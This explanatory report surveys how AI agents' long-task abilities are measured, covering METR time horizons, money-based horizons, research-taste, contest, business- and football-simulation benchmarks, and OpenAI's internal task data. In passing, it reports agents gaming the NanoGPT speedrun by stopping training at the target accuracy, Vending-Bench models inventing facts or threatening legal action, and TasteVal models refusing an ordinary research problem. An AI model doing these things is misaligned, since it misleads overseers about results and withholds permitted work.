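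METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. So a 50% chance at a given length is an average over tasks, and an agent may nearly always succeed or nearly always fail at one particular two-hour task.

If agents were especially weak at planning far ahead, early mistakes should do more damage in longer tasks, so the failure rate per minute should rise with task length and the ratio would be above 0.32. METR's results show no sign of such a weakness, but they can't rule it out, because variety among tasks lowers the ratio and could hide the effect.

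### From two seconds to a working week

METR's estimates have risen from seconds to more than a working day in seven years. In the table, the values for GPT-2 and o3 come from METR's original study, the value for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder and the rest from Lee. The table combines results from two versions of the task set, which can give different results for the same model. GPT-5's horizon, for instance, was 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version and about 3 hours on the second.

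| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

If horizons grow by a constant factor each year, plotting their logarithms against models' release dates gives a straight line whose slope determines the doubling time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months) for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon for o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain, which suggested that progress had sped up.

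The researchers trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if those tasks are unusually easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long but the slope hardly changes. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only 3.3 doubling times, a little under two years at the original rate.

By late 2025, the best agents were completing many of the longest tasks, so METR needed harder ones. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that took at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series and every 89 days for models released since 2024.

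The extra tasks weren't enough for long. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released the next month, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. To find an upper limit, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee reports that David Rein, a researcher at METR, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

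The estimate still surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts much too conservative, although she didn't take the exact estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

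METR released its next version, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as part of a wider set of tests of how much AI could speed up AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks, and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, where models did worse than at coding.

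In late 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best public models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He inferred this from Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a test on tasks of that length.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. AI would reach that length in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives. Both dates assume that the trend continues. METR says it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it also notes that a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and that nobody can tell from the early part where it will level off.

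### Who the human testers were

Every time horizon depends on how long the tasks take humans, and Nathan Witkin has objected that METR's testers are a poor standard for skilled work. METR concedes much of this. Its testers were professionals, but they didn't know the project behind each task, so they probably took longer than an expert who does equivalent work every day. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could complete in two hours.

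The researchers tested how much this matters on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same gap held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours based on maintainers' times.

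Leaving out the failed attempts causes a different error. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. Suppose five skilled people try a task. One finishes in an hour, and the other four give up after six hours. METR would record the task as taking one hour, so an agent that solved it would get too little credit.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much such problems matter. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so the horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

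The doubling time is stable because multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger testers, and lacked the data to check. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and AI has progressed faster than the chart shows.

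SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software, may show the opposite effect. METR's researchers applied their method to it and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The human times for this benchmark were estimates of how long someone familiar with the code would need, and the researchers suspect that the estimates were especially low for the easy tasks. Suppose a contractor needs 20 minutes for an easy repair and 5 hours for a hard one, but the estimates are 5 minutes and 4 hours. If an AI system progressed from the easy repair to the hard one, its time horizon would appear to have doubled 5.6 times instead of 3.9.

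*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems. It finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, which is encouragingly close to recent estimates from METR's tasks. But its horizons are much longer: about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, nearly five times METR's figure. A statement such as "AI can now do 12-hour tasks" therefore means little unless it specifies which tasks it covers and whose completion times the hours measure.

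Human times get harder to measure as tasks get longer. Timing three people on each of ten 100-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study. Cotra notes that this is why METR's long tasks currently have guessed times more often, and the problem will get worse as agents improve.

### Does a longer horizon mean better planning?

The pass-or-fail scoring doesn't separate planning from knowledge, execution or recovery from errors, but METR does exclude long tasks that involve no planning. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could easily divide the work. METR's example of a task that does count as long is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This requires memory and adaptation over many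 steps, but not necessarily a plan made far in advance.

To see why agents fail, METR's researchers read the records of 63 failed attempts in their original study and sorted them by cause:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
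| Other | 1 | 1 |

Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's. The clearest improvement was that o1 rarely repeated an action that had already failed. The two models' failures aren't directly comparable, because o1 completed more tasks and so failed on harder ones. Still, the horizon rose tenfold between the two models, and at least part of the increase came from better recovery from failed actions. The researchers attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

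The models are old, the sample is small, and the categories overlap. An agent that gives up too early may have planned badly or misjudged how close it was to finishing. We would learn more about planning by reading the records of current agents in the same way than by adding another point to the chart.

An agent may also succeed at software tasks without much foresight, by trying many approaches quickly. A programmer who chooses a bad design can usually delete it and start again, and an automated test often reveals the mistake within seconds. The couple can't withdraw their notice in August and try a different plan for the summer, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might still give them poor advice about a decision that takes ten minutes to make.

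A tester could measure the contribution of planning by running the agents twice, once as usual and once with a good plan written by an expert. If the plan raised the horizon from 12 hours to 40, poor planning was probably holding the agents back. If the horizon stayed at 12, the obstacle would more likely be knowledge, execution or recovery from mistakes. The Apple researchers saw no improvement when they gave models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, but software tasks leave far more room for a plan to help.

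### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have a definite success criterion, unlike most jobs. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than real economically valuable work and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs.

The researchers tried to measure the effect by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel and whether the environment changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They especially struggled when they got no feedback on their progress or had to search for information they needed. Both conditions are common in long-horizon planning, where feedback arrives late and the relevant facts aren't provided.

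However, success on the messier tasks improved at a similar rate to success on the cleaner ones, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau. This is decent evidence that AI progress isn't confined to tidy problems. But even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the result may not extend to work that only an expert can judge. In a later study, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

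Writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style horizons are more than 30 times too long for real research tasks inside AI companies. Some of that gap comes from the difference between contractors and experts, which METR had already found could be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, so the size of the gap depends a lot on whether the horizon is measured at 50% or 80% success.

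Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent had a 12-hour horizon in software and one a hundred times shorter in another field, its horizon there would be about seven minutes. The software figure is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether an agent can plan a power grid or an office move.

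### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to using human time to measure how difficult a task is for AI. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes a person several minutes, but a calculator does it almost instantly. People can recognise a friend's face in an instant, which computers could not do for decades. An AI system could therefore get a longer horizon just because the testers included more tasks that are slow for people but easy for computers.

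METR argues that the time humans need for its tasks predicts AI success on them well. In the original study, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates across models. This supports using it for these tasks but doesn't show that the relationship would hold for others. GPT-5's results also varied considerably among tasks that take humans around two hours.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

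Fithian's finding weakens the case for treating every doubling as an equal amount of progress. If the 12-hour estimate is even roughly right, AI has been improving faster than the chart alone suggests. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, mostly within the easy range, then eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, when each doubling was harder.

The flat range also makes some 80% horizons hard to interpret. When an agent's success rate barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small improvement in reliability can move its 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the upper end, which may partly explain why its ratio was so far below Ord's prediction.

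### Why 50%?

Marcus and Davis also question the 50% bar, since few employers would keep someone who failed half their tasks. A higher bar makes a system look much less capable. Naam reports an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, while METR could no longer measure its 50% horizon reliably.

METR replies that the trend hardly depends on the success rate chosen. In its original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. This is a good answer for forecasting progress, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent today should use the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

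Horizons at stricter success rates are hard to measure. The curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure mostly reflects the shape of the formula. At that level, a single broken task can be mistaken for an agent failure and change the result. METR says an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, all very short, and that reliable human times for such tasks are difficult to get. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times out of 100 would learn more by testing it a few hundred times on the company's own work.

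The 50% bar is close to the human testers' own success rate on HCAST and RE-Bench, where they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%). Some may have run out of time or stopped trying, so this rate doesn't measure what people can do with enough effort. But an agent that completes half of the two-hour tasks isn't necessarily worse at them than the people who set the standard, and the horizon doesn't show which would do better if both had the same budget.

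## How do AI systems and people compare when both do the same long task?

We can't infer from a 12-hour time horizon whether an agent would beat a person given the same 12 hours, or the same money. To find out, testers need to give people and agents the same problem and the same budget, and score them on a scale that suits both. METR did this in 2024 with the seven research-engineering problems of RE-Bench, and OpenAI did it in 2025 with PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published AI research. In both tests, as METR later noted, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The models tested are now well out of date, so it remains unclear at what budget people overtake newer models, or whether they still do.

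### What a 1% speed-up costs

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* looks for the crossover between people and agents in terms of money, which METR considers a more natural unit than time for plotting both on the same axis. Measuring in money also lets testers include the cost of experiments, which can exceed the cost of the agent that runs them.

The test problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 AI processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

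METR estimated the price of human progress from the project's history rather than recruiting people to work alongside the agents. It first interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and related discussions. That gave about 10 hours for each 1%, but the AI's estimates for the six records were more than a third too low, and correcting for this raised the figure to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

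Six AI models then tried to improve on the 78th record, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including computing costs. Training times vary randomly from run to run, so METR repeated every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with a horizon of about $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% by the end of its run. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% for the same $10,000.

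Opus 4.8's $3,300 horizon depends on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort. Its estimate leaves out background thinking and conversation, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over the year. That would add about 28 hours to each of the contributor's 18 records, compared with an average of 24 hours for the six records covered in the interviews.

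Some of the agents' gains were also of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes included stopping training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy, which passes the test but wouldn't help anyone train another model. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, mostly by adjusting the same few settings, whereas human contributors more often changed the model's design. GPT-5.5 seems to have avoided ideas that take longer to produce results. However, METR adds that large improvements had probably become rarer by the time the agents started.

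As The Decoder points out in *METR introduces a new metric*, the runs didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, all of which came out by late July 2026. Evidence on newer models comes from a different test.

### Choosing which experiments to run

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with 24 human researchers on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting the text on which to train a language model. To measure skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at programming, they had each person or model only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI programmer, Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

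The researchers had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two of them attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main score, the *compute multiplier*, measures how much sooner one side reaches a result that both achieve. If an expert needs all 40 hours of computing to reach a final score that the model reaches after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model took all 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

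Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts. Both models refused one of the eight problems, so their averages cover only seven. The multipliers for individual problems often differed by orders of magnitude, so another set of seven could have given a very different average. The comparison is demanding, though, because it sets a model's average run against the best of two or more experts.

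Opus 5.5 and the experts had the same budget of time and computing for experiments, but their costs differed. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including wages at $119 an hour. The model was ahead at about a thirtieth of the cost. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, people cost far less than GPT-6 Astra.

Models have improved much faster at reaching a given score early than at raising their final score. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear sign of acceleration. These measures can diverge because progress usually slows late in an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few points, a model that gets those points slightly sooner in its own run saves many hours of computing without finishing much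 higher.

There is also some evidence that newer agents use a long time budget better. The solution improved after the 30th hour of computing in 43% of Fable 5.1's runs and 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway. Neither side was very inventive. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 solutions from the AI systems, and it found no component missing from the published literature. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a known method and 8% changed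 part of one.

*TasteVal* gives AI systems and people fast feedback, since scoring a solution typically takes under ten minutes. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score and the method of calculating it, and Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this harder version, so 0.54 understates how Opus 5 would compare with people who also worked without scores. Still, the lead in the main test may not extend to research whose results take months to arrive.

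### A ten-hour contest and its rematch

Programming contests compare AI with some of the world's best programmers instead of typical experts. AtCoder, which runs such contests in Japan, holds an annual final with a heuristic division. Contestants in this division keep improving their solutions to an open-ended problem until time runs out.

In 2025, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won this division over ten hours with a score about 9.5% higher than that of a custom OpenAI model, according to Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. The model finished second, ahead of all the other human finalists. It had led for most of the ten hours, so this was another case in which a person overtook an AI system late in a long task. Dębiak won even though he had hardly slept during several competitions over three days, according to heise online's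 *AI loses in coding duel*.

The 2026 final lasted two days, and the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. OpenAI's system won easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed this was hard to predict. If he is right, the time the best human programmers need to match the AI rose from less than ten hours to several days within a year. The comparison is rough because the two finals used different problems.

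The system also won the algorithm division, where contestants must find efficient methods for computing exact answers. It solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300, and there were two problems that none of them solved. The system took about three hours and several failed attempts to solve one of the hardest problems. Psyho thought such systems used to find a solution quickly or not at all, while this one could keep working until it succeeded.

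People and AI had the same amount of time in these contests, but their costs may have differed. OpenAI's system used a small harness that let it use more computing during the contest. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, reports that its agent beat 804 human participants in a smaller heuristic contest, using $1,300 of computing. The company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that an earlier version placed 21st in a field of 1,000 in May 2025.

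In a contest final, each side attempts one set of problems once, so the result can't show how often the system would win. But wins this large in two divisions in the same week are hard to attribute to luck. As with METR's software tasks, these wins are weaker evidence about foresight, because contestants get quick feedback.

### A simulated year in business

A simulator can test choices whose consequences appear months later without the test itself taking months. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has an AI agent run a simulated start-up for a year, starting with $200,000. The agent chooses contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and pays salaries each month. If the money runs out, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

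Several rules delay the effects of a decision. Completing a contract permanently raises the pay of everyone who worked on it. Suppose a $5,000 contract in January adds $600 to the monthly payroll. The contract looks profitable, but by December the raises have cost the company $6,600 over eleven pay days. They may still be worthwhile, because employees also become more productive with each success. Repeated work for one client builds trust, which can eventually halve the work on that client's contracts, though it slightly lowers the company's standing with other clients. An agent that always takes the most lucrative contract misses out on this reduction in work.

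Some clients are dishonest. Their contracts pay well, but after the agent accepts one, the work grows until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35% of the advertised payment. The simulator never identifies these clients, so the agent has to work out who they are from its own failed contracts. It also sees only its 20 most recent turns, so it will forget what it learned unless it saves it in a notes file.

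He and colleagues tested 12 models with three runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million. GPT-5.4 also averaged more than $1 million. Seven of the 12 models lost money on average, and several went bankrupt in at least one run. Ranking by average funds therefore favours a different style of management than ranking by the worst run would, but the worst run is hard to estimate from three runs per model.

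*YC-Bench* has no human baseline. It compares the models with a simple script that always takes the highest-paying contract and puts everyone to work on it. Opus 4.6's result of $1.27 million shows that it managed the company better than GPT-5.4 Mini, but a competent human manager might have made far more or gone bankrupt.

Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine, inspired the design. He and colleagues point out that mistakes show up much sooner in Vending-Bench. If an agent sets the wrong price, sales drop the next day. Even so, every model in the original tests sometimes got stuck in a loop of failures and rarely recovered. Some also invented facts or threatened legal action.

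### Twenty years in charge of a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulated time to 20 years and also had people play. The player manages an invented football club, buys and sells footballers, negotiates contracts and invests in facilities. The game stops for decisions 340 to 400 times. A youth academy takes years to produce benefits, and nobody ever learns a footballer's true ability. Scouts' estimates are permanently biased, so a good manager has to learn how far to trust each scout. At each stop, an AI agent's only memory of earlier stops comes from the game's records and a notebook it keeps.

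For a run that reaches the end with positive results, the score is:

*S* = 18 ln(1 + *H*/60) + 10 ln(1 + *V*/40) + 6 ln(1 + *M*/80)

*H* counts honours, with 100 points for a league title and 20 for finishing in the top four. *V* is the value the manager has added to the club, and *M* is the value of the squad, both in millions of the game's currency, adjusted for inflation. Because of the logarithms, each further success adds less to the score. For example, 500 honours points add 40 to the score, and 1,000 add 52. A gap of 16 points is large, because closing it through *V* alone would take roughly five times as much added value.

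Six people played, all for the first time. The 15 AI models had three runs each against 15 clubs run by scripts:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Script that can see all hidden information | 95.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (highest average among the models) | 90.9 |
| Best human | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (13th among the models) | 74.6 |
| Second-best human | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (lowest average among the models) | 36.9 |
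| Script following sensible management rules | 17.1 |
| The other four humans | −3.8 to 5.4 |

The six people averaged about 23, lower than every model. A manager dismissed by the club's board can restart up to three times, at a reduced score. Four of the six people were dismissed for good, whereas all 15 models reached the end of every run. The models clearly did better than people who have never played.

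That is a low standard for human planning. The best human spent ten hours on the game, or about 90 seconds per stop, and the second-best spent four hours, or about 36 seconds per stop. One of those dismissed had played for an hour and a half. Someone who had finished the game several times and had a reason to spend two weeks on it might do far better. The AI models hadn't practised either, but they could read every report in full at every stop.

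Four models' scores varied by more than 20 points across their three runs, which the averages don't show. Kimi K2.6, which came second, hardly varied. The human scores come from single runs, so they can't show how consistent any one person is.

FM-Bench also provides unusually direct evidence that a long horizon changes which models do best. In one of the three simulated worlds, the correlation between the models' ranking after five years and their final ranking was only 0.19, rising to 0.78 after 15 years. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th.

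Wang and colleagues then put all 15 models in one league, where they competed for the same footballers. Fable 5 won again, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth. The most successful managers could win the title year after year against scripted clubs, but when the models played each other, ten of them won it at least once and the champion kept it only twice in 19 attempts. A plan that works against fixed opponents can therefore be much less effective once rivals respond to it. No people took part in this league, so it doesn't show how well human managers would adapt.

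### Household chores

People still clearly outperformed AI agents in a test of simulated housework. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongAct, a set of 300 household routines with an average of nine goals each. In one routine, the agent has to put a laptop and a mug of pens on a desk, bring a cup of coffee and turn on the lamp. The agent chooses where to go and what to pick up, but doesn't have to control a robot's joints. Each step is a short movement, a turn or a single interaction with an object. People typically need more than 500 steps, while AI agents often take more than 2,000.

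People left 93% of the relevant objects in the right place and condition, compared with 59% for GPT-5. GPT-5 completed 16% of the routines without a mistake, but this figure isn't comparable to the 93% because it counts whole routines rather than individual objects. If a routine had nine independent requirements and people met each 93% of the time, they would complete 52% of routines perfectly. By the same calculation, GPT-5 would complete less than 1%. It actually completed 16%, which suggests that its mistakes were concentrated in the harder routines.

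GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. The effect of the harness is more informative. Zhu and colleagues built one that splits an instruction into goals, remembers where objects are and checks the agent's work. It raised the score of a larger model in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family from 6.1% to 51%. Removing the error checking reduced accuracy by roughly 40%. Much of what looks like poor planning in a model without a harness may therefore be poor memory or a failure to notice that a step went wrong.

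### Do newer models repeat the old mistakes?

In *YC-Bench*, agents often accepted several contracts at once, spread the same employees across them and missed the deadlines. FM-Bench showed similar overcommitment, but in a model that *YC-Bench* had also tested. In FM-Bench's shared league, that model, Gemini 3 Flash, made 452 transfer offers and led the table after five years, but its board dismissed it twice late in the game and it finished 13th. The newer Fable 5 made 91 offers in the same league and half as many decisions overall as Gemini 3 Flash.

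Agents also lose track of what they have learned or promised. In *YC-Bench*, note use was the strongest predictor of success that He and colleagues examined, yet in two-thirds of the runs the agent never listed any client to avoid. In the later FM-Bench, every model kept notes, but many kept them badly. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever deleted anything, so current plans got lost among old ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote so much each season that no plan lasted. Contract renewals show the effect of forgetting a known deadline. Fable 5 typically opened talks 18 months before a footballer's contract ran out, while Opus 4.8 typically waited until ten months before and started a fifth of its talks in the last six months.

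Models still struggle to learn from delayed or indirect feedback. Dishonest clients offered 32% of the contracts in *YC-Bench*, and half of the models accepted their contracts more often than random choice would have. Failure to spot these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. In FM-Bench, a selling club never reveals the lowest price it would accept, and it raises that price after each rejected bid. The typical model made 30 offers for every footballer it signed, even after years of rejections. Fable 5, the best model, needed nine, while the script that could see the hidden prices needed one.

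Some agents worked out the right policy and then didn't follow it. In the shared league, Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better footballers, and made a similar note in year 19, but it finished with about 2,100 million unspent. Across the 15 models, those that held more idle cash tended to score lower (correlation −0.50), although with so few models this could be chance.

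The models tested on FM-Bench predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. People made some of the same mistakes as the models, such as leaving cash idle and bidding blindly. But Wang and colleagues also saw people do things the models rarely did. For example, they dropped failing policies partway through and set themselves standing rules. One person signed every contract for the maximum length, which removed most of the renewal deadlines. The researchers suggest that a person and a model might manage the club better together than either does alone, but they haven't tested this yet.

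## Do test results carry over to real work and to judgment?

Most tests so far use *verifiable tasks*, whose results a computer can score quickly. But much long-horizon planning consists of *judgment tasks*, which experts have to assess because no quick, objective score exists. For example, a laboratory choosing a line of research for the next five years can't define success precisely in advance. Lee adds that real workplace tasks often depend on other people's tasks, and that goals may change as people work.

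AI systems also have an advantage on verifiable tasks because of how companies train them. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and in coding and maths a program can supply it by checking the answer. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where this training is harder to apply. Tasks with checkable answers are therefore easier both to test and to train on, so rising benchmark scores could overstate progress on other work even if developers never trained on the benchmarks.

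People who share METR's chart online often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. That claim needs evidence from real work, and AI companies have begun to publish such evidence about their own work.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to coding agents throughout the day. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

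Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could distort the results for judgment tasks, which are the most likely to have such outcomes. Suppose 30 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail, and the other 35 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

In November, OpenAI published newer figures, using an updated method:

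| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures count tasks that agents completed on their own. In the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Success rates vary so much between kinds of work that this effect could be large. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно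 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The categories differ in breadth and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
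| Writing inference code, which runs finished models | 25% |

Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code. If monitoring grew from 10% to 50% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. People may also hand over harder work once they trust an agent, which would bias the success rate downward.

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Doubling the length lowered October's success rate from 46% to 35%, a much smaller difference than the one between the top and bottom of the table. Agents did worst at inference code, although a computer can test whether it runs and how fast, and did well at communication, which has no objective score. This is surprising if agents do best where results are easy to check. The classifier may be more lenient when there is no test to fail. TechRadar reports that work that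 looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Do benchmarks overstate horizons thirtyfold?

Google published similar data when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, though for only one period. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses both companies' data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, higher than OpenAI's own because he allows for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

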